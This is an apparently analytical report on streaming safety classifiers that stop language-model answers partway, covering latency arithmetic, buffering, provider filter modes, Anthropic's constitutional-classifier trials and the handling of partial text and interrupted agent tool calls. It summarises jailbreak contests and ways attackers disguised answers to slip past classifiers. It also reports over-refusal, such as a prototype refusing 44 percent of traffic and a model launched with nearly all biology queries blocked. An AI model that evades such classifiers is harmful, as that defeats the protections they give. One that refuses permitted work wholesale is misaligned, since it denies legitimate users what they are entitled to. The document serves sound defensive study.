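If a model writes a token every 20 milliseconds and a classifier needs 50 milliseconds to flag a harmful one, the user sees the harmful token and the two after it. The server sends these three tokens at 0, 20 and 40 milliseconds, and the stop arrives at 50, before the next token is due at 60. The number of tokens exposed is the classifier's delay divided by the time per token, which is 2.5 here, rounded up to 3.

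If ρ, the ratio of the time a check takes to the time the model takes to generate a token, is below 1, the stop arrives before the next token. Kavumba and colleagues timed their classifiers on Nvidia H100 chips against two Llama models. The ratio ranged from 0.24 to 0.97 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.02 to 0.10 for the slower 70-billion-parameter model. At 0.97, the check finishes only 0.3 milliseconds before the next token. These figures are averages, so an occasional slow check would probably let another token through.

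A guard that reasons at length is too slow to supervise a live stream. The one Na tested took 10.12 seconds per verdict, compared with 67.6 milliseconds for ResponseGuard. By the formula, at 20 milliseconds per token, the user would receive about 505 more tokens before the reasoning guard's verdict and 3 before ResponseGuard's.

### Delay and throughput

This calculation assumes that the classifier starts work on each token as soon as it arrives. A classifier that takes 50 milliseconds per token and handles one at a time can't keep up, because it scores 20 tokens a second while the model writes 50. Its delay is 50 milliseconds for the first token and grows with each token after that.

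In a 400-token answer, such a classifier would finish scoring token 130 after about 6.5 seconds, when the user had already received almost 200 more tokens. It would reach token 160 only after the model had finished the answer. The formula from Kavumba and colleagues would still give two extra tokens. For ratios above 1, it therefore holds only if the classifier can work on several tokens at once.

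One solution is to score all the waiting tokens together. If a pass over three new tokens takes about as long as a pass over one, no backlog builds up. Each token waits for the current pass to end and then for its own pass to finish. This takes 50 to 90 milliseconds in this example, so two to four more tokens are shown before its score is ready.

HaloGuard's speed illustrates the difference between delay and throughput. On one H100, Lenin and colleagues measured 22.2 milliseconds to score one token of a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds to score one token from each of 64 answers at once. Scoring 64 answers together gives a total of 2,705 tokens a second. They also report this as 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream, which is 23.7 divided by 64. This figure helps in estimating costs, but each of the 64 users still waits 23.7 milliseconds for a token to be scored.

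At that speed, HaloGuard scores about 42 tokens a second for each answer. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, HaloGuard would be about 60 tokens behind by the end of a 400-token answer. Checking fewer answers at once would hardly help, because HaloGuard scores only 45 tokens a second even with a single answer. It would easily keep up with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which generates about 10 tokens a second.

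The delay stayed between 22 and 23 milliseconds after 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Most of the time for a single answer is spent starting each calculation on the chip, and Lenin and colleagues expect that a standard optimisation, which they didn't apply, would shorten it substantially. This may be why HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, took more than twice as long per token as StreamGuard, with 8 billion.

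Checking less often also prevents a backlog. A 20-token sentence takes 400 milliseconds to write at the speed in the example, so a classifier like ResponseGuard has time to check it before the next one ends. But without a buffer, the user can see the whole sentence before the classifier checks it.

### What a buffer costs

Suppose the server always holds back the latest n tokens. The user waits n × g longer for the first word, and after that the text arrives at its usual speed. Let d be the number of harmful tokens the model has written when it reaches the one that triggers the stop, including that token. If the classifier keeps up with the model, the exposure is

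d + ⌈r/g⌉ − 1 − n

or zero if this is negative. The table uses the same speeds as before, 20 milliseconds per token and 50 per check.

| Tokens held back | Added wait | Exposure, d = 1 | Exposure, d = 20 | Exposure, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3 | 22 | 102 |
| 3 | 0.06 seconds | 0 | 19 | 99 |
| 22 | 0.44 seconds | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 50 | 1 second | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 102 | 2.04 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

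A three-token buffer, which no user would notice, makes up for the classifier's slowness. Longer buffers are needed only when the classifier recognises harm late or the stopping rule requires more evidence. Doubling the classifier's speed would shorten the buffer by just one token, whereas stopping at the fifth flagged token instead of the first could lengthen it by a dozen. About a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful answers are labelled harmful, so even a perfect classifier would need to read roughly 15 words to flag five.

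A short buffer therefore seems worthwhile for most services. Holding back 50 tokens delays the start by one second and keeps users from seeing any part of a passage that the classifier flags within the passage's first 48 tokens. The delay is longer with a slower model, at about five seconds for the same buffer with the larger Llama model.

A server can also hold each token until the classifier has cleared it. A slow classifier then makes the user wait longer but doesn't expose them to more harmful text. As Kavumba and colleagues note, if the model is faster than the classifier, the text appears at roughly the classifier's pace. If the classifier scores one token every 50 milliseconds, a 400-token answer takes 20 seconds to appear instead of the 8 seconds the model needs to generate it.

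### The modes that providers offer

*Content streaming*, part of Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud service, describes a default mode that buffers text and releases it in chunks. The alternative, Asynchronous Filter, has no buffer and adds no delay. Microsoft guarantees that this filter flags a violation within about 1,000 characters of where it occurs. At four characters per token, that is roughly 250 tokens, almost twice the 128 extra tokens that made Anthropic's working classifier appear not to work.

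When Microsoft announced this mode in November 2023, it warned of a trade-off with safety and limited the mode to customers approved to modify their content filters. Any customer can now switch it on.

AWS says its default mode, which also holds text for checking, is more accurate, presumably because the service scans every chunk before sending it, not because the classifier itself improves. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* shows that developers can set the mode in each request. An application could therefore hold answers on sensitive subjects for checking and stream the rest immediately, whereas Microsoft's setting applies to a whole deployment.

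The table also includes the default mode of NVIDIA's toolkit, NeMo Guardrails.

| Service and mode | When text reaches the user | Flagged text that can get out first |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default | After the check | None from the flagged chunk |
| Microsoft, Asynchronous Filter | At once | About 1,000 characters |
| AWS, synchronous (default) | After the check | None from the flagged chunk |
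| AWS, asynchronous | At once | Whatever the service sends before the scan ends |
| NVIDIA, default | Before the check, which covers 200 tokens at a time | The 200 tokens and any sent during the check |

Chunk size matters in every mode. At 20 milliseconds per token, a model takes about a quarter of a second to fill a 50-character chunk, the default for AWS agents, and four seconds to fill one of NVIDIA's 200-token chunks.

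Smaller chunks need more checks, which may also cost money. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway, software that passes traffic between an application and a model. The gateway can collect tokens in chunks and send each chunk to AWS for checking. A 400-token answer takes 8 checks if each chunk has 50 tokens, and 40 if each has 10. But by default Kong's policy checks only the request, so chunk size has no effect until the operator also turns on checks of the answer.

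## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, 2025 to 2026

The best-documented system that stops answers partway protects Anthropic's Claude models. At first it covered only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic has published attack trials, compute overhead and refusal rates for two generations of the system, which makes it possible to examine what stopping an answer midway adds in practice.

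### Rules and synthetic examples

The system is named after its constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. In the version for chemical weapons, restricted topics include acquiring and producing certain chemicals, and permitted topics include common medicines, cleaning products and school chemistry. The constitution also permits harmful topics from other fields, such as counterfeiting money, because these classifiers should react only to chemical weapons.

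Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and reworded these examples, put some into the style of known jailbreaks, and added ordinary harmless text. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

Adding examples generated from the permitted list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40 percent. False alarms have to be rare, so a classifier that mistakes school chemistry for weapons chemistry needs a very high threshold, which makes it miss more attacks.

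An input classifier reads the request before Claude answers, and a streaming output classifier checks the answer. In tests, the output classifier was more accurate when its output was a word, like the input classifier's, but Sharma and colleagues chose a numerical score because it made streaming simpler.

The output classifier receives only the answer, so it can miss harm in an answer that makes sense only alongside the request. The input classifier partly compensates because it is also trained to block requests for answers in code.

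### The human trial

To test a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack it for a reward. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants had to find a single method that got detailed answers to all ten dangerous questions.

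None of the 113 reports they submitted did so. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No report contained more than five answers in full detail, though the best participant answered six across several reports.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the contest asked only for a universal method, since a method that worked on just some of the questions would already reveal worrying gaps. By that standard, the nine reports show that the classifiers partly failed. The reports matter most for short tasks, where a single answer may be enough.

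The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses that much will block many attacks without recognising them. The trial therefore shows that classifiers can resist determined attackers, but not that they can do so at a refusal rate users would accept.

### The improved version

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7 percent.

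The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations and amounts to about 19 extra refusals, an increase that was not statistically significant. With the broader CBRN rules, the same method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74 percent.

Chemists would notice the system more than most users. In a sample of ordinary conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6 percent of requests, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test, compared with 1.5 percent of those in an easier test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

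In automated tests, the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Anthropic opened a demonstration of it in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

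The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service in two ways. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone planning an attack could find that out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have fixed weaknesses in a live service as they appeared.

### What the output classifier added

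Sharma and colleagues tested the parts of the system on a random tenth of the queries from the human trial. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Safety-trained model | About 14% |
| Safety-trained model and input classifier | 2% |
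| Safety-trained model and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave few useful answers, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The input classifier blocked about six in seven of the attacks that worked on the safety-trained model, and the output classifier blocked three quarters of the rest.

Sharma and colleagues added the input classifier first, which removed 12 percentage points, and then the output classifier, which removed another 1.5. They don't report a result for the output classifier alone. These figures don't show that the input classifier is eight times as effective, because if both catch mostly the same attacks, whichever is added first accounts for most of the reduction.

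The queries also came from people attacking a system with both classifiers. If they had faced only the input classifier, they could have concentrated on getting past it and might have succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. The comparison may therefore understate what the output classifier adds against attackers who adapt.

The comparison measures the benefit of checking answers at all, not the benefit of checking them as they stream. A classifier that read each complete answer before releasing it might have blocked just as many attacks. Stopping partway lets the service show text sooner, but users may see some harmful text before the stop. Sharma and colleagues found this in 1.17 percent of attempts.

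The output classifier accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the estimated 23.7 percent increase in compute. The estimate assumes an average of 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of answer, with input and output classifiers of the same size, so the output classifier reads only 3 percent of the text. It also assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, after it is complete. Checking an answer repeatedly as it grows could take more compute.

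### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing showed that attackers could make Claude disguise a harmful answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Such disguises can also make the answers worse. Sharma and colleagues tried two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer, and Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. They were worried by the wide difference, which suggested that attackers might find disguises that reduce the quality of answers less.

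The January 2026 redesign replaced the two separate classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes it, always taking the preceding conversation into account. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier already worked well in this role.

Using it increased the compute needed for the safeguards by about 50 percent. Sharma and colleagues explain that a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 had replaced a smaller one for reading the answers. The increase is surprisingly large if answers make up only 3 percent of the text, as in the 2025 estimate. Reading an answer in many batches may take much more compute than reading it once, or the traffic may have changed.

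### A cheap first check

To reduce computation, Sharma and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, so its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10 percent of traffic. If it costs 1 unit per conversation, the cascade costs

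1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units

on average, compared with 3 units for running the large classifier on everything. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the total cost was 5.4 times lower than that of the exchange classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that if an attack gets past the weak classifier in a cascade, it never reaches the strong one. Their early cascade used probes for the first check and performed well on existing attacks, but they hadn't tested it against people trying to defeat it.

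### Training the probe to wait

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe that reads activations from all of Claude's layers and requires almost no extra computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, Sharma and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Like the first output classifier, the probe learns from verdicts on whole exchanges, so ordinary training would raise its score even on the harmless opening of a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The loss is

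w₁ × BCE(y, p₁) + w₂ × BCE(y, p₂) + … + w_T × BCE(y, p_T)

where y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is the cross-entropy loss used for the first output classifier, and pₜ is the probability of harm that corresponds to zₜ, the average raw score over the latest 16 tokens. The weight is

wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / (e^(z₁/τ) + … + e^(z_T/τ))

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Sharma and colleagues set it to 1.

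Suppose an exchange has only two positions, with average scores of −3 and +3. These correspond to probabilities of about 5 and 95 percent.

| Exchange | Loss at −3 | Loss at +3 | Equal weights | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.05 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.55 | 3.04 |

The low score in the harmful exchange incurs almost no penalty, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless and raise its score when the harm appears. But one high score is enough to bring nearly the full penalty in the harmless exchange.

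When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then decides on the combined score

0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

About 5.5 percent of traffic reaches this step. Combining the two works better than using either alone because their errors tend to differ. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### Results of the redesign

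Sharma and colleagues ran a new set of trials with eight questions, offering up to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table includes the 2025 design, which they rebuilt for the comparison.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Compute cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
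|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rates favour the redesign, but they are based on few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no better than the 2025 design, a result as good as two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries would occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large from the 2025 design would arise by chance about one time in twenty. This is reasonable evidence that reading the answer together with the request helps, but it doesn't show which of the three newer systems is the most robust. The trials also used different versions of Claude,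 and the researchers changed half the questions and the reward scheme partway through the project.

The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on who tests the system. In the reward programme, nobody found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two classifiers. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Sharma and colleagues report that about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version produced no universal jailbreak, but they report no comparable result from outside experts.

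The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the final version with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the 2025 design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The same article describes the refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent, but that earlier figure came from narrower rules and different thresholds. The rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073 percent of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Still, 0.05 percent is only 1 query in 2,000, and some of those flags may have been correct. Sharma and colleagues measured this rate over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment,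 where a system typically scores live traffic without acting on it.

These results give little information about how early the system stops an answer. The researchers compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges and counted an attack as blocked if a flag came at any point, even at the last token. They acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed. The human trials are more informative because participants could submit only text they had received, but a harmful fragment with less than half the detail still counted as a failed attack.

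### Broader rules for stronger models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards also cover cyberattacks and much more of biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cyber safeguards as a probe followed by a classifier, modelled on the earlier design. In the chat apps, a flagged request now goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, which inconveniences a user flagged by mistake less than a refusal would.

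Stopping partway matters more on tasks like these, because they take many steps and the harm may become clear only late. On a benchmark in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns (rounds of the model's work) out of a maximum of 300. Anthropic reports that with the safeguards on, Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations. If that includes this benchmark, the turns before the flag were mostly harmless preparation. But these evaluations did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

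Tests that tried to evade the classifiers gave mixed results. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could restart whenever it was blocked, completed 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5 and 57 percent with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. A public contest on a similar system drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, though two attacks worked on particular tasks. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, so they had fewer options than a well-equipped attacker would.

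Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably complete long ones. The institute cautions that these results are interim and that the time taken doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others. The results suggest that long tasks are harder to get past the classifiers than single questions, perhaps because each step gives the system another chance to intervene.

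False alarms were far more common than in the January paper. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That isn't directly comparable with the January paper's 0.05 percent of queries, since a session can contain many queries, but the broader rules clearly affected many more people. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

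According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations also complained that they couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent.

Anthropic responded in August by rewriting the constitution, spelling out harmless uses in more detail and retraining the biology classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Everyday health questions now mostly reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but the company chose a wider safety margin for cyber requests because the new model was more capable.

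The low refusal rate in the January paper therefore depended heavily on how narrow the rules were. Anthropic's published figures combine answers the system interrupted with requests it diverted before Fable 5 wrote anything, so neither the fallback rates nor the complaints show how often it interrupted an answer.

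## What is left after a stop

When a service stops a streamed answer partway through, it can leave the text already on the screen, clear it, or replace it with another answer.

Suppose a classifier stops the bread recipe at token 200, after "12 kilograms" has appeared on the user's screen. The server can cut the answer off, withdraw the text or replace it, but it passed its own commitment point when it released the text. Cutting the answer off leaves the wrong amount on the screen. Withdrawing the text helps only if the user hasn't yet read or copied the amount. Replacing it can also correct a user who has read it. None of the three reverses an action that a program has already carried out.

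### How the Claude API reports a stop

When a classifier stops Claude, the developer's program receives a response with status code 200, which web servers use for success, and the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's developer documentation *Refusals and fallback* as of November 2026. Another field can name the policy area, such as cyber or bio, and give an explanation that the app can show the user. The response may contain a partial answer or no text. When Anthropic first documented these stops in 2025, it supplied no explanation, and developers had to write their own message.

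| What happened | Status | How a program can tell | Text received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier stopped the answer | Success | Stop reason "refusal" | None or a partial answer |
| The model declined | Success | By reading the text | The model's refusal |
| The input failed validation | Error | Error code | No answer |

A classifier's stop counts as a success, so software that monitors only errors will miss it. Even in a batch of requests, a refused item is marked "succeeded".

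Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the stop reason is empty when a stream opens and arrives only in a later message. If a classifier stops the answer, an app that displays each piece of text immediately will therefore have shown the partial answer before it receives the stop reason.

An answer that reaches its length limit is also incomplete, but it has a different stop reason. Anthropic suggests showing this text with a note that it is unfinished, or asking the model to continue. After a classifier stops an answer, developers should discard the text. An app that ignores the stop reason could present a partial answer as complete, so a user could see the paracetamol advice without the daily maximum.

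### Resetting the conversation and trying another model

A program normally sends the earlier conversation with each new question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A harmless follow-up can therefore trigger another stop if the original request is still there, so developers have to remove or reword the flagged turn. Rewording the request may not help if the classifier reacted to a web page.

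A request that fails will usually fail again on the same model, so Anthropic recommends trying a different one. In October 2025, it suggested that developers who often got refusals switch to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Developers can now have Anthropic's server make the switch, use Anthropic's software development kit to do it, or write the retry code themselves.

The server option is off by default and still in beta. Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model according to the policy area, or name up to three models to try in order. The switch happens only when a classifier stops the model. If the fallback model is overloaded, the program receives the original refusal. Some policy areas, including requests for the model's hidden reasoning, have no recommended fallback.

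With this option, the server drops the partial answer and the fallback model starts over, unless the developer requested streaming. In that case, the fallback model receives the partial text and continues from it. Anthropic tells developers that "nothing you have already received is invalidated", so the text that came before the stop stays on the screen.

Handing a partial answer to a fallback model seems to conflict with the general advice to discard partial answers. It also resembles the harmful-start tests, in which many models rarely refused once they had received a sentence or so of harmful text. The risk may be lower than in those tests, because the fallback model has its own safeguards and the partial text may be harmless. Measuring how often fallback models refuse after such handovers would show whether there is a real problem.

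By default, the Claude apps switch to another model after a stop. Users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Without the notice, the switch would hide both the stop and the change of model. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a backlash against silent downgrades by Claude Fable 5 and on Anthropic's change of course.

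### Who has to remove the partial text

Anthropic tells developers to discard partial answers, which makes them responsible for text that Anthropic has already sent and can't delete. A developer who wants to be sure that users never see this text has to wait for the stop reason before displaying anything, which loses the benefit of streaming. Anthropic also charges for the tokens streamed before the stop, even though the developer has to discard them.

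The moderation scores that developers can request from OpenAI don't stop the model, so OpenAI tells developers to review them before showing the answer or acting on it. If the answer is streamed, developers have to hold all of it back until they have done so. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, so an app that automatically deleted flagged answers would delete some good refusals.

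If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may instead delay the stream while it runs extra checks. If a check fails, the request ends before any tokens appear, so there is no partial answer to clean up. *Additional safety checks*, a help page for ordinary users as well as developers, describes a similar delay for some requests about biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that seeing a notice about the check doesn't mean the user has broken a rule.

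According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers with a zero-data-retention arrangement may get an error in the middle of a stream if the system judges a request suspicious. Their software then has to handle the error and a partial answer. A program using Claude is also left with partial text when an answer is stopped, but it gets a success code instead of an error. An app that works with both providers needs to recognise both signals.

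According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a filter that blocks an answer clears the response's content field, even when the answer is streamed, and a separate code gives the reason. But an empty field in a later message can't erase text the app has already displayed, so the developer would still have to remove it.

Google's adjustable filters, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, are off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models unless a developer turns them on. Filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information always run.

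### Answers that disappeared from the screen

In consumer chat services, the same company usually runs the model and the app, so it can withdraw text itself. In the best-documented cases, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek withdrew text for political censorship rather than to prevent harm, but these cases still show how much a user can learn from text before it disappears.

In January 2025, Deutsche Welle journalist Jinhan Li tested DeepSeek's chatbot in Chinese and English for *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (2025). In English, the chatbot wrote 677 words about the detention camps in Xinjiang, then deleted them two seconds later and suggested another topic. It did the same with an 800-word answer about Tibet. The article quotes both deleted answers and advises English-language users to save theirs quickly.

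A user couldn't read 677 words in two seconds, but could start reading while the chatbot was still writing. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of that length takes about 18 seconds to write. Someone who reads four words a second would read about 80 words before the answer vanished, and a screenshot could capture more. Futurism described a screen recording that a Reddit user made of another vanishing DeepSeek answer.

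Stopping an answer partway doesn't necessarily keep the information from the user. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) reports that a user asked which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The chatbot had already answered with the picture's name and date when it broke off at the word "Tiananmen" and a stock message appeared.

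A separate program probably makes these deletions, because the models behave differently outside the official services. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the companies' web versions censored many prompts that the downloaded models answered. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, got answers about Tiananmen from a small DeepSeek model on a laptop, while the web version deleted its answer. That comparison is weaker because the two models were different.

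Western services have withdrawn answers too. 404 Media reported that Microsoft's Copilot had nearly finished explaining the slang word "gyatt" when it stopped mid-sentence, deleted the explanation and proposed a different topic. The article quotes the deleted definition. In *Content may violate usage*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complained of losing answers to everyday requests, such as an email about a survey deadline. The user took quick screenshots to keep them. One complaint can't show how common this was. But when a flag is a false alarm, withdrawal removes a useful answer that the user has started to read, and it doesn't prevent someone who wants a harmful answer from saving it first.

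Services may also replace an answer with a standard message. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes a moderation layer in Copilot and Gemini that stopped answers to some election questions and returned such a message. The user learns from it that the service won't answer, but the message doesn't correct anything the user has already read.

### Stops during a task

When a model works as an agent, the service may interrupt it partway through a tool call, which can change what the call does. Suppose an agent is writing an instruction to delete the folder "photos/duplicates" and the text ends after "photos". Most programs would reject the instruction as incomplete, but one that tries to repair unfinished input might delete the whole photo collection. If a call is incomplete because the answer reached its length limit, Anthropic tells developers to request it again with a higher limit.

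A complete call can still be harmful, so it needs a check before it runs. Delaying a call is also less disruptive than delaying prose, since no reader is waiting for its first words. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of cybersecurity agents to compare each sensitive call's target, action and arguments with what the customer has authorised. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the software should block the call. When a person needs to approve an action, the software can save the task's state and resume from there later.

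OpenAI runs its tool checks on functions that developers define, but not on tools that OpenAI hosts or on the built-in tools for running commands, operating a computer and editing files. Developers need other controls for those tools, some of which can do the most damage.

Switching models after a stop also risks repeating an action. On a stream, Claude's fallback model receives the original model's text but not its tool calls. Suppose the cooking assistant's app sends the flour order as soon as the tool call's arguments arrive, and a classifier then stops the rest of the answer. The fallback model may have no record of the order and could place it again. The app can reduce this risk by waiting for the stop reason "tool_use", which means Claude is ready for the app to run the tools.

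Anthropic also tells developers to edit the history they send back on the next turn. They should drop calls that the original model made to the developer's own tools before the switch, and keep calls to tools on Anthropic's servers only if those calls have a result. This keeps the conversation valid, but removing a call from the history doesn't undo anything the call did.

A stop can also leave a task worse off than if the agent had never started. If an agent is moving a hotel booking and a classifier stops it after it cancels the old reservation but before it makes the new one, the customer has no room. In Anthropic's service for hosting agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. Anthropic warns that the stop reason can then be "end_turn", the same value as for an answer that finished normally. A program that checks only the stop reason could report the booking as done.

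Large tasks often involve several models, and each needs its own way of handling stops. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so a helper model can stop while the main agent keeps working. In tests of AI systems, a stop can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. In evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, an agent stops after a refusal unless the tester has set it to retry, and the software then scores the unfinished attempt.

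To repair a half-finished task, the application needs its own record of completed actions. Anthropic's stop signal includes a policy area and an explanation, but doesn't list those actions.
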